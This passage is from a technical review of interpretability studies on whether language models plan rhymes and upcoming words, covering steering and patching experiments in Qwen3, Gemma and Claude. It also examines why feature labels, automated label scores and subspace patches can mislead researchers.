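Replacing a whole state avoids artificial activation strengths but can still create an unnatural combination. If the newline state comes from a line ending in "fear" while the current line still ends in "fright", the model receives conflicting rhyme cues, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. Ma and Rui acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether Gemma-3-27B uses the newline state during normal writing or responds to it only after a patch.

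The test can also miss a plan because the last word is left intact, and the model may recover the original rhyme from "fright". The unpatched positions could have the same effect in the animal experiment. A low rate at the newline may therefore show only that the model doesn't rely on that position alone.

To test whether a model normally uses a representation of the rhyme, a researcher should remove information without supplying a new rhyme. Maar and colleagues did something close to this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model no longer rhymed well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, although the second line led up to the rhyme best when both were available.

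This supports the view that Gemma 3 27B normally uses the newline, but as one of two sources. It also qualifies Ma and Rui's hand-off. In their experiments, the last word lost its influence after about layer 30. The newline could still be unnecessary from then on, because when attention to it is blocked, heads that would usually read the rhyme there may attend to the last word instead.

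## Whether the words in between are chosen to reach the planned word

Backward planning is harder to show than forward planning because an intervention can change the words before a rhyme without making them suit the new ending any better. When one word in a line changes, the rest of the line usually changes too.

In the carrot couplet, for instance, "habit" is no more natural after "His hunger was like a raging" than after "His hunger was like a starving". Let $x$ be the text before the line, $m$ the original middle, $m'$ the middle that the model writes under the intervention, and $T$ the target word or group of words. Backward planning then requires

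$$P(T\mid x,m')>P(T\mid x,m)$$

To test whether the words in between are chosen to reach the planned word, researchers have to replace those words, keep everything else the same, and measure how readily the model produces the planned word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies future events in stories, also argues that a stronger causal account needs to show effects on both the target and the context that prepares for it.

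Hanna and Ameisen looked in Qwen3 models for effects of a planned word on the words leading up to it, and found them mainly in short phrases and larger models. Maar and colleagues report such effects in all 23 models they tested.

### Articles and verbs in Qwen3

Grammatical agreement is easier to test than poetry because a rule determines which preceding word suits the target. Hanna and Ameisen wrote three sets of prompts that use such rules. "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" calls for "is 1", and a Spanish description of an octopus calls for "el pulpo". They measured recall, the share of prompts needing a particular word on which the model writes that word:

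| Task | Prompts | Recall of the commoner word | Recall of the rarer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") | Above 0.8 in every model | Zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| are / is | 360 | High in every model | Very low at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") | High, but not perfect in any model | Rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

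The small models failed on "is" because they didn't use the number to choose the verb, even though they could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model wrote the correct number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still wrote the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B instead tended to write "1" after a wrong "is", changing the number to suit the verb.

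Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the features for planned words, such as the "accountant" features active at "is". They set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied their activations by five on prompts it got wrong. Zeroing lowered the probability of a correct "an", and multiplying raised it sharply, slightly more in larger models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which a model can choose by default without knowing the noun.

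Multiplying also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have some of the necessary mechanisms. They had far fewer planning features active on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. Qwen3-14B had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either.

As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same token. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help. The improvement therefore depends on which features they strengthen.

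An "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, because the direction it writes happens to point towards the output vector for "an". This simpler explanation needs to be ruled out, but strengthening the feature can also affect the article indirectly, by changing later features.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so the altered features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing them now did less harm, and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore influence the article largely through later features, including those that promote "a" or "an".

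Hanna and Ameisen argue that the model does not simply treat "an accountant" as a single long word, because the interventions also work on "is 1", which is hardly a fixed phrase. But the interventions had little effect in Spanish, probably because Qwen3 had few planning features active on those prompts.

A small test in Chinese gave a more mixed result. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and the noun determines which one. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that each called for a different measure word, then replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another. The model then produced the inserted noun's measure word in between 20% and 52.2% (47 of 90) of the possible pairings, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better. The direct route alone gave about half the effect, so simple links between nouns and measure words explain much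 more here than they do for English articles.

In a further experiment using fragments of children's stories, strengthening the "accountant"-type features often made the models write the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. The features can determine which of the two articles a model writes when the prompt already calls for one, but they don't usually make it build a phrase around the noun.

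### Rhymes in Qwen3, and features for short phrases

To test rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete couplets from 985 first lines that Qwen3-32B wrote on 43 topics. Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. To change the rhyme, they multiplied the rhyme-sound features active at the end of the first line by −3 and inserted those from another couplet at seven times their original activation. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted.

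Steering also changed the middle of the line. Hanna and Ameisen measured this by counting how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before they diverged. Random sampling also makes lines diverge, so they used it as a baseline. Steered lines diverged no sooner than sampled lines in the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but they diverged sooner in the 8B and 14B models.

However, the new middles didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original ones. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each original line and each steered line, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from either middle, so the inequality above did not hold.

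When the models completed the steered middles without steering, they returned to the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% from the original middles. The test included only couplets where the model had already rhymed successfully, which inflates the second figure, so the gap may not show that the original middles prepare for the original rhyme. In the larger models, the differences lean towards backward planning but are small.

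Hanna and Ameisen found possible planning on a smaller scale, in the few couplets where a feature such as "say night" becomes active before the rhyming word. To test whether these "say X" features also influence the words leading up to X outside poetry, they used 100 short fragments from TinyStories. For each model, they took the ten words with the most such features and raised those features' activations to three, five or seven times their original values.

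Strengthening the "say night" features changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "say dream" features often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". An output counted as a full success only if it contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and had new words before it that suited the target. A Claude model judged coherence and agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 examples. Hanna and Ameisen judged by hand whether the preceding words suited the target.

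Even in Qwen3-14B, only 10% of outputs met all the conditions, though the share generally grew with model size. Strong steering could make a model write the target word where it made no sense, or write only that word. The cat sentence is still a good example of backward planning, because "in the" prepares for "night" and does not appear in the original continuation. But Hanna and Ameisen say their uncertainty about "say X" features is rather high.

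### Regenerating the last word

Maar and colleagues measure backward planning in couplets by checking whether a line still leads to its rhyme when nothing else calls for one:

1. The model writes 1,000 second lines for one rhyme family, 50 for each of 20 first lines.
2. The researchers delete the first line, so the text no longer calls for a rhyme.
3. They delete the last word of the second line, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every".
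4. The same model writes a new last word.
5. They count how often this word belongs to the original rhyme family. "Trick" would count here because the deleted first line ended in "brick".

For the steered version, they use lines that the model wrote while steered towards another rhyme family, and count words from that family. They don't steer the model while it regenerates the last word.

Some words would rhyme by chance, so they compare the result with how often the regenerated words fall into the *other* rhyme families. Let $r_{fg}$ be the share of lines written for family $f$ whose regenerated word belongs to family $g$. With ten families, the regeneration rate $R$ and the chance baseline $B$ are

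$$R=\frac{1}{10}\sum_f r_{ff},\qquad B=\frac{1}{90}\sum_{f\neq g} r_{fg}$$

If the lines contained no information about their intended rhyme, $r_{fg}$ would depend only on how common family $g$ is, and $R$ would equal $B$. For example, suppose there are only two families, "-ight" and "-oat". Lines written for "-ight" end in an "-ight" word 30% of the time and an "-oat" word 2% of the time. Lines written for "-oat" end in an "-ight" word 20% of the time and an "-oat" word 6% of the time. Then $R$ is 18% and $B$ is 11%. Words in "-ight" are much more common in both sets, but this raises both averages, so it does not explain the difference between them.

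The regeneration rate was above chance in all 23 models. Larger models generally scored higher on the planning measures, as did instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests. The steered lines led to their new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs.

The unsteered result could partly reflect subject matter. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or stars, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "night" even if the model didn't plan a rhyme. The steered result is better evidence because the first line comes from a different rhyme family. But Maar and colleagues built the steering vectors from hidden states at words such as "night" and "light", or at the newline after them, and these states may carry the words' meaning as well as their sound. Steering could therefore make the model write about stars, which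 would also make "night" a likely ending.

### Answering questions with "a" or "an"

Maar and colleagues also tested whether a planned answer affects the article before it. They paired 20 nouns so that one noun in each pair needed "an" and the other "a", as in "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they used 13 questions to build steering vectors and five others for testing. For each pair, they added seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

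Every prompt began with two solved examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane". The researchers steered the model from one noun towards the other at a single token near the end of the question. The target noun became more frequent, but it reached only a fraction of its normal frequency on questions that strongly suggested the other noun. The choice between "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

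This shift could occur even if steering never changed a representation of the noun. The vector might only make "a" more likely than "an". Once the model has written "a", "eye" no longer fits and "heart" becomes more likely. Maar and colleagues call this improvisation, and tested for it in Gemma 3 27B with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began with "Now there", so the model had to choose a verb before the number.

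Half of the 80 questions had the answer 1 and half had the answer 3. When the researchers steered from 3 towards 1, the model wrote "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. On the question about keys, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. But when they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore can't explain why the answer changed, which suggests that the vector also altered a representation of the answer.

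However, the evidence is thin. Each answer had only ten test questions, and if the question about keys was one of them, it alone contributed 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points for "is". When the researchers steered in the other direction, from 1 towards 3, the model wrote "are" 52.8% of the time but never "3". This would be expected if the model were improvising. Maar and colleagues call the evidence for planning on this task suggestive.

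Maar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that implicit planning is universal, and say it is present in smaller models than researchers had thought, "starting from 1B parameters". That was the smallest size they tested, so they did not find a threshold below which planning disappears.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The studies disagree about articles ("a" and "an") partly because they set different standards. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether a model reliably writes "an" when it should, while Maar and colleagues ask whether steering changes how often it does. If steering raised a model's use of "an" from 5% to 15%, the model would meet Maar and colleagues' standard but not Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen's finding that stronger planning features help the 4B and 8B models is compatible with Maar and colleagues' results.

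The prompts may also have made a difference. Hanna and Ameisen put one randomly chosen example before each article prompt, and 77% of the examples in their set use "a". Small models that copy the article from the example would therefore do badly on "an". Maar and colleagues showed the models one example of each article.

The conflicting results on couplets are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and stop steering before they regenerate the last word, so the remaining words are the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering. If the steering is strong enough to determine the last word on its own, words in between that lead up to it better can make little difference.

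Their comparison also appears to include the lines in which steering failed, and there is little reason to expect those lines to suit the new rhyme. For example, if the new middle raises the chance of reaching the target by 20 percentage points when steering succeeds and has no effect when it fails, a 40% success rate gives an average gain of only 8 points across all lines.

Hanna and Ameisen's intervention may also have been incomplete. Their rule for finding rhyme-sound features misses many of them, so a model might prepare for a rhyme using features they never changed. Maar and colleagues instead add a vector that can include every difference between two rhyme families.

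Regeneration is therefore probably the more sensitive test, but a model can more easily pass it for reasons other than planning, such as a shared subject. A rate above chance shows that a line contains some clue to its rhyme, though the clue may be weak.

Both couplet tests accept any word that rhymes, so a model needs less backward planning to pass them. The "-ight" family includes nouns such as "night" and "light" and adjectives such as "bright", so many unfinished lines can end with at least one of them without preparation. The choice of "an" before "accountant" is much more restrictive. Maar and colleagues had only limited success steering towards "night" rather than "light", so their couplet results are evidence about rhyme families, not individual planned words.

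The choice of models also matters. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3, which is weak at rhyming for its size. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. The size at which planning appears in Qwen3 may not apply to other model families. But Maar and colleagues also found regeneration rates above chance in Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement.

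A single model may also plan on one task and not on another. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested whether Gemma 2 2B represents a future token and whether that representation influences the tokens before it. The model planned in some programming tasks and improvised in others, with no clear pattern. It also improvised on a poem for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. In some cases it planned towards a wrong answer, so the quality of its output is not a reliable sign of whether it planned.

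Maar and colleagues make a good case that lines written by small models contain clues to their rhymes, but scores above chance don't justify the word "universal". Hanna and Ameisen's agreement tests are better evidence of backward planning, because they trace an effect from features for a specific word to the article before it. Their negative result on couplets is less certain, since the test could have missed a modest effect.

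### Forecasting the noun before choosing the article

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, September 2026) provides more evidence that small models look ahead when they choose an article. Allomorphs are different forms of the same word or word part, such as "a" and "an". The study covers three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

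Kim and Lee first looked for a direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They trained a linear classifier only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The classifier was right on all 41 exceptions for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. The direction therefore represents the initial sound and not just the first letter.

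Kim and Lee's Future Lens probe reads the hidden state just before the article. Its top-five accuracy for the word after the article was about 90% in the small models. In Llama 3.3 70B it was 81.8%, compared with 45.1% at randomly chosen positions. Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model's top predictions were the correct article and then the correct following word. The figures therefore describe text that is easy for the model to predict, and don't measure how often it forecasts a noun in general.

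To test whether the model uses the forecast, they mapped the sound direction back to the position before the article. Let $W$ be the matrix that the lens uses to turn the state before the article into a forecast of the final state at the article. Kim and Lee constrained $W$ to be orthogonal, so its transpose reverses the mapping. If $d$ is the sound direction, the corresponding direction before the article is

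$$s=\frac{W^{\top}d}{\lVert W^{\top}d\rVert}$$

They replaced the hidden state's component along $s$ with its average value for the other article. For example, if the component averaged −2 before "a" and 3 before "an", they would set it to 3 in a state that normally led to "a". In a test on 2,000 examples per model, this changed the model's top choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. The figure for the 70B model was 86.1%. Similar interventions changed 74.9% of choices between French "le" or "la" and "l'", and 66.3% between Italian "un" and "uno".

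This is strong evidence that the direction $s$ affects the article, but weaker evidence that a planned noun does. Just before the article, the hidden state must also encode whether the model will output "a" or "an". In the last layers, where the intervention works, $s$ might overlap with the direction that promotes one article over the other. Steering along $s$ would then change the article directly, regardless of which noun the model had forecast. A test like Hanna and Ameisen's, with later features frozen, could help distinguish this direct effect from one that depends on a planned noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation.

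Their intervention also changes only the forecast's initial sound, and they count only changes of article. They do not test whether replacing "accountant" with "lawyer" in the forecast would make the model write "a lawyer". The study supports the idea that a representation of the upcoming word's initial sound helps determine the article, but Hanna and Ameisen's experiments are more direct evidence that a feature for a particular word does.

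## Why the label on a feature may be wrong

Training a dictionary produces numbered features. A person or another language model then labels some of them, for example as "accountant" or "rhymes with night". Hanna and Ameisen's evidence for backward planning depends on these labels, and so does the evidence that Claude plans its rhymes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats each label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

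The label "rabbit" on a future-word feature is a hypothesis with three parts: the feature represents "rabbit" and not something that often accompanies rabbits, its activity at the newline concerns a word still to come, and the model uses the feature to write that word. The first part can be true even if the others are false.

### The sound just read and the word to come

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", and a feature becomes active at the newline. In other texts, it fires on "night", "light" and "sight". It might represent the sound of the line just finished, a rhyme that the next line still has to supply, or the particular word "night". All three labels fit what the researcher has seen, but they predict different things elsewhere:

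| Where the researcher looks | Sound just read | Rhyme still due | Planned word "night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline after the second line of an "-ight" couplet | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Line break after "fright" in a letter or news story | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Two first lines ending in "tight", one leading to "night" and the other to "light" | Equally active | Equally active | More active before "night" |

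Feature 5862 in Gemma 2 9B tends to fire on words that rhyme with "night", but a feature that represents the sound of the word just read would do the same. Choosing the right label therefore requires comparisons like those in the table.

Poems that alternate two rhymes would give a sharper test than couplets, in which the sound just read is always the one due next. If the first two lines of such a poem end in "night" and "day", the sound just read at the second newline is "-ay", but the next line has to end in "-ight". At the third newline, the sound just read is "-ight" and the next line has to end in "-ay". A feature for a coming "-ight" rhyme should therefore be active at the second newline and inactive at the third, while a feature for having just read "-ight" should do the opposite.

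The comparison in the last row of the table needs two different first lines. Sampling many endings for one first line can't show whether the feature is more active before "night", because the model computes the newline state before it writes any ending, so the state is the same in every sample. The probability that the model will end in "night" can vary between first lines, and a feature for that word should be more active when this probability is higher.

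An intervention that changes a future word may also act on the sound of a past word, rather than on a representation of the future word. Ma and Rui patched between prompts whose first lines end in "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", or "fright" and "fear". The words in each pair are close in meaning but sound different, so the subject of the line hardly changes, but the rhyme that the next line needs does. When a patch from the "night" prompt made a model end its line in "eerie light", the patch might have carried the sound of "night", a requirement to rhyme with it, or the word "light", since any of these would produce the same result.

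When Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", the test line always ended in "tight", which rhymes with both. The sound of the earlier rhyme therefore can't explain why steering changed the share of lines ending in each word. The subject of the lines used to build the vectors might. They kept only first lines that led the model to the intended word at least 80% of the time, and lines that strongly suggest "night" are probably about darkness or sleep. A vector that represents this subject would make "night" more likely even if the model had not selected a word in advance. Building the vectors from lines matched for subject would help rule this out.

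The best evidence that a feature represents a specific word, rather than only its sound, still comes from Claude. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a feature for the sound alone would not favor either word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the first line stayed the same and the ending could change to "habit".

The "rabbit" features are active only at the newline. If they represented just an association between rabbits and the carrot mentioned earlier in the line, we would expect them to be active at "carrot" too. The association may still help Claude choose "rabbit" from among the possible rhymes, which is compatible with planning. A useful control would be a line about a carrot that ends in a different sound. If the "rabbit" features still fired at its newline, they would be weaker evidence of a planned rhyme.

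A feature labelled as a rhyme family may also respond to spelling rather than sound. If the tokeniser split every word in the family so that the last token was the same, the feature might respond only to that token. Maar and colleagues checked their rhyming words and found that between 51% and 72% are single tokens, depending on the model family, and that split words don't always share an ending. In Gemma 2, "flair" ends in the token "ir" and "glare" in "lare". The results barely changed when they used only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. Rhyme steering therefore doesn't depend on a shared final token, although an individual feature still might.

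### What top-activating texts can hide

Researchers often label a feature by reading the ten texts that activate it most and looking for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the pattern can depend on which collection the texts come from.

One study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, used one vector of 768 numbers for each of 624,712 sentences. Neuron 221, one entry in that vector, responded most to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences were questions from the website Quora. In sentences from Wikipedia articles, it responded most to historical events with a date at the start. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Each set of sentences suggests a clear but different label for the same neuron.

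To measure how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether the sentences had activated anything. Both annotators found a pattern for:

- 20 of 25 neurons (80%);
- 27 of 33 random directions (82%);
- 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%).

The sentences that activated a random direction most strongly looked as meaningful as those that activated a neuron most strongly, even though a random direction has no special role in the model. A consistent set of top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent anything. Each neuron's top sentences also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

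Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes, but mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the direction in each dataset.

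They did find directions along which a word became steadily more or less common. In any one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, we would expect about $0.270\times0.227$, or 6.1%, so most of these trends seem to be specific to a single collection.

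The experiment concerned whole sentences and ordinary neurons, whereas dictionaries are meant to give each feature one meaning, so its numbers may not hold for sparse features. But a narrow collection of texts is a problem for them too, because couplets are rare in general text. Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 40 in articles about pet rabbits and only 4 at the newline of a poem. The top ten texts would all come from the articles. They would not show what the feature responds to at an activation of 4, which might be animals in general or short words ending in "-it". To label the feature's role in the poem, a researcher needs texts that activate it about as strongly as the poem does.

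*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial defence against the illusion for units that researchers identify by the token they promote. Such a unit should promote its token in any context, and each of the paper's sets of top texts came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper accepts that the illusion could still arise if a unit activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

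This defence applies to only some of Hanna and Ameisen's planning features, because their selection rule also allows features to be chosen based on their top texts alone. Those features are more vulnerable to the illusion.

### How automated labels get their scores

People can't read the most strongly activating texts for millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. *DECODE* (2026) notes that these models often produce unfaithful explanations, so researchers also score the labels. In simulation, researchers give a second model the label, and it predicts how active the feature is on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the true activations. In fuzzing, researchers give the second model the label and texts with some tokens marked, and it judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

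A label with a high score may still misdescribe what a unit does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text its label described and on no other text. They also changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected the model's use of the concept in the label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role in the model's use of the concepts.

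The scoring data can have flaws of its own. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 texts in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. The measure is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{active texts accepted}}{\text{all active texts}}+\frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

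A scorer that accepts everything gets 20 of 25 texts right but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

The active texts are 17-token excerpts, cut so that the feature's strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the label and accepts a text whenever its ninth token is marked. This rule scored 0.979, while the language models given the labels averaged 0.838.

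Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software, and the exact figure depends on guessing the right version. If the marks in the inactive texts fell at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be clear. But a second rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969, and that score doesn't depend on where the marks fall in those texts.

A score of 0.838 is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer can beat it without reading the label. The language models do not seem to have relied on the ninth-token rule, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few texts where it gave the wrong answer.

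Chen proposes that a scorer should beat every simple rule that ignores the label, and that its score should drop sharply when it is given another feature's label. On ordinary text cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 over 49 features with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about when the features fire, but the higher correlation corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activation.

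Labels about future words are also hard to check because the evidence may lie outside the excerpt. If a feature peaks at a newline, a 17-token window includes eight tokens after it. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the newline, so many windows would end before the rhyme appears. In those cases, a scorer couldn't tell whether the label "predicts a word rhyming with night" was right.

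Ordinary inactive texts, such as a paragraph about taxes, don't help much either in testing whether a feature represents a past or a future rhyme, because both labels predict that it will be inactive. The survey of sparse autoencoders recommends hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the active ones but should not activate the feature if the label is right. For a future rhyme, a news story with a line break after "fright" would be a hard negative, though the scorer would also need the following line.

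### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a feature covers only half of what it does. If $e_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads and $d_i$ the direction it writes, then, leaving out normalisation and constants,

$$z_i=f(e_i\cdot h),\qquad \text{direct effect on the score of word }v=z_i\,(u_v\cdot d_i)$$

where $u_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $v$. The top-activating texts are evidence about $e_i$, and the words that the feature promotes are evidence about $d_i$. In a sparse autoencoder the two directions tend to be similar, because the feature helps to rebuild the vector it reads. A transcoder feature reads one vector and helps to predict another, so a feature that fires on "carrot" could perfectly well promote "rabbit".

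In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels based on the texts that most activate a feature with labels based on the feature's output. For the output-based labels, they either listed the tokens closest to the direction the feature writes, or amplified the feature and recorded which tokens became more likely. These labels predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than the text-based labels did. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.

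A feature that captures a pattern in the input may not have an understandable effect on the output, which matters for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score for the first property and an output score for the second. Few features scored highly on both. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

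A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence against planning if the researcher chose the features by the texts that activate them most strongly, because such features may detect a rhyme without being able to produce one. Features chosen by their output can instead promote a word too directly. Jacopin's features made the model write the word at the start of the next line instead of the end.

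The formula also leaves out a feature's effects on later features, which can depend on the context. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active when it adds 4 and 5. By default, these features promote the answer "9". In a line of code that multiplies the sum by 3, other features indicate that more steps remain, and the same addition features help to produce "27". A label such as "say 9" would be misleading there.

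The top texts can obscure what a feature does. Another addition feature responds when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references, where it seemed unrelated to arithmetic. Someone who read only the references might have called it a "citation" feature. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year. The journal's numbering starts from 1959, and $1959+36=1995$. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

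### A word feature in an unusual place

Hanna and Ameisen remark that their planning features appear simply to represent the planned word, whether or not the model is planning. The "accountant" feature can fire in a text that has just mentioned an accountant, and it can also fire at "is" before the model has written "accountant". Its label should be "accountant" in both cases, because "planned accountant" would describe only the second.

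Evidence that a feature represents a future word must show that the feature is active before the word appears, that the earlier text doesn't already explain this activity, and that changing the feature changes the text that follows. Early activity alone isn't enough because it might only be a response to what the text has already described. For example, a description of a job is likely to activate a feature for the job's name, whether or not the model is about to write that name.

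Hanna and Ameisen's graphs show why a feature's effect matters. They measured the share of total influence on the output that passed through planning features. This share was larger when the models correctly wrote "an" than when they failed to. For "a", the relation was weaker and reversed, even though about as many planning features were active. Features with equally good word labels therefore contributed differently in the two cases, which a count of active features would not have shown.

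Some features carry information about upcoming text without representing any future word. Hanna and Ameisen gave the label "near end of line" to Qwen3 features that tend to fire two to four tokens before a line break. If the label is right, activating these features early should make the model rhyme early. When they raised the features to five times their usual strength near the start of a couplet's second line, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens sooner than normal. Sometimes the model produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the features, these models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed.

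### Names for groups of features

To make an attribution graph readable, someone has to sort its features into groups and name each group. They usually know which word the model wrote. If that word was "accountant", they can easily put features for money, offices and professions in one "accountant" group, although some of them may represent only the description in the prompt.

A group name also hides differences between the features in the group. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in three languages, and grouped 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. "Multilingual" fairly describes the group, but it doesn't mean each feature has the same role in every language.

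The words that activate a feature can't always show whether it belongs in a group. Claude has many features that seem to fire only on "small" or only on "hot". The researchers chose the ones that most influenced the answer, then checked their choice by replacing the "small" group with the "hot" group, which made Claude give the opposite of "hot". This is good evidence for the group as a whole, but it doesn't establish that every feature in the "hot" group represents temperature, because a few strong ones could produce the entire effect.

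Hanna and Ameisen's random-feature control has a similar limit. Strengthening random features didn't help the models write "an", which shows that the selected features are special in some way, but not that their labels are right. A stricter control would strengthen features for other professions whose names begin with a consonant sound, such as "lawyer". If that also produced "an", it would be evidence against the "accountant" label. Blind labelling would also help. Bolukbasi's annotators didn't know which sentences had activated a neuron, and people who label graphs could work without seeing the model's answer.

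Automated judges can't yet fully replace people here. Hanna and Ameisen found Claude unreliable at judging whether a steered model had adapted the earlier words to suit the target, and claims of backward planning depend on that judgement.

### When a patch creates its own effect

Researchers sometimes patch only part of a hidden state, such as its component along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how this can change the output as expected even when the direction doesn't represent the concept being studied.

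Take a hidden state with two numbers. The first differs between rhymes, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second has a strong effect on the rhyme, but is always zero in these poems. The state for "fright" is $(-2,0)$ and the state for "fear" is $(2,0)$. A researcher patches from "fear" to "fright" along the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$h'=h_{\text{fright}}+\big(v\cdot(h_{\text{fear}}-h_{\text{fright}})\big)\,v=(-2,0)+(2,2)=(0,2)$$

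The patch changed the second number from 0 to 2, which changed the rhyme, even though that number was 0 in both poems. It used a difference between the poems that doesn't affect the rhyme to activate a pathway that the model was not using. Replacing the whole state would have given $(2,0)$ and left the rhyme unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2 models, both when the models chose which of two names should complete a sentence and when they recalled facts. The danger is greatest when researchers look for a direction by optimising its effect on the output, since this can produce a combination like $v$.

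In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover explanations that researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They also attribute the published cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. On this view, a direction isn't false merely because part of it has no effect on the model's output.

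The reply gives good reasons not to reject every such direction, but the arithmetic above still holds, and a successful patch along one direction is not enough to label it. Comparing that patch with a whole-state patch takes little extra work and is informative. In Qwen3-32B, for example, replacing the entire newline state redirected only 1% of rhymes. If patching a single direction at that newline redirected most of them, the patch would most likely have activated something the model doesn't normally use there.

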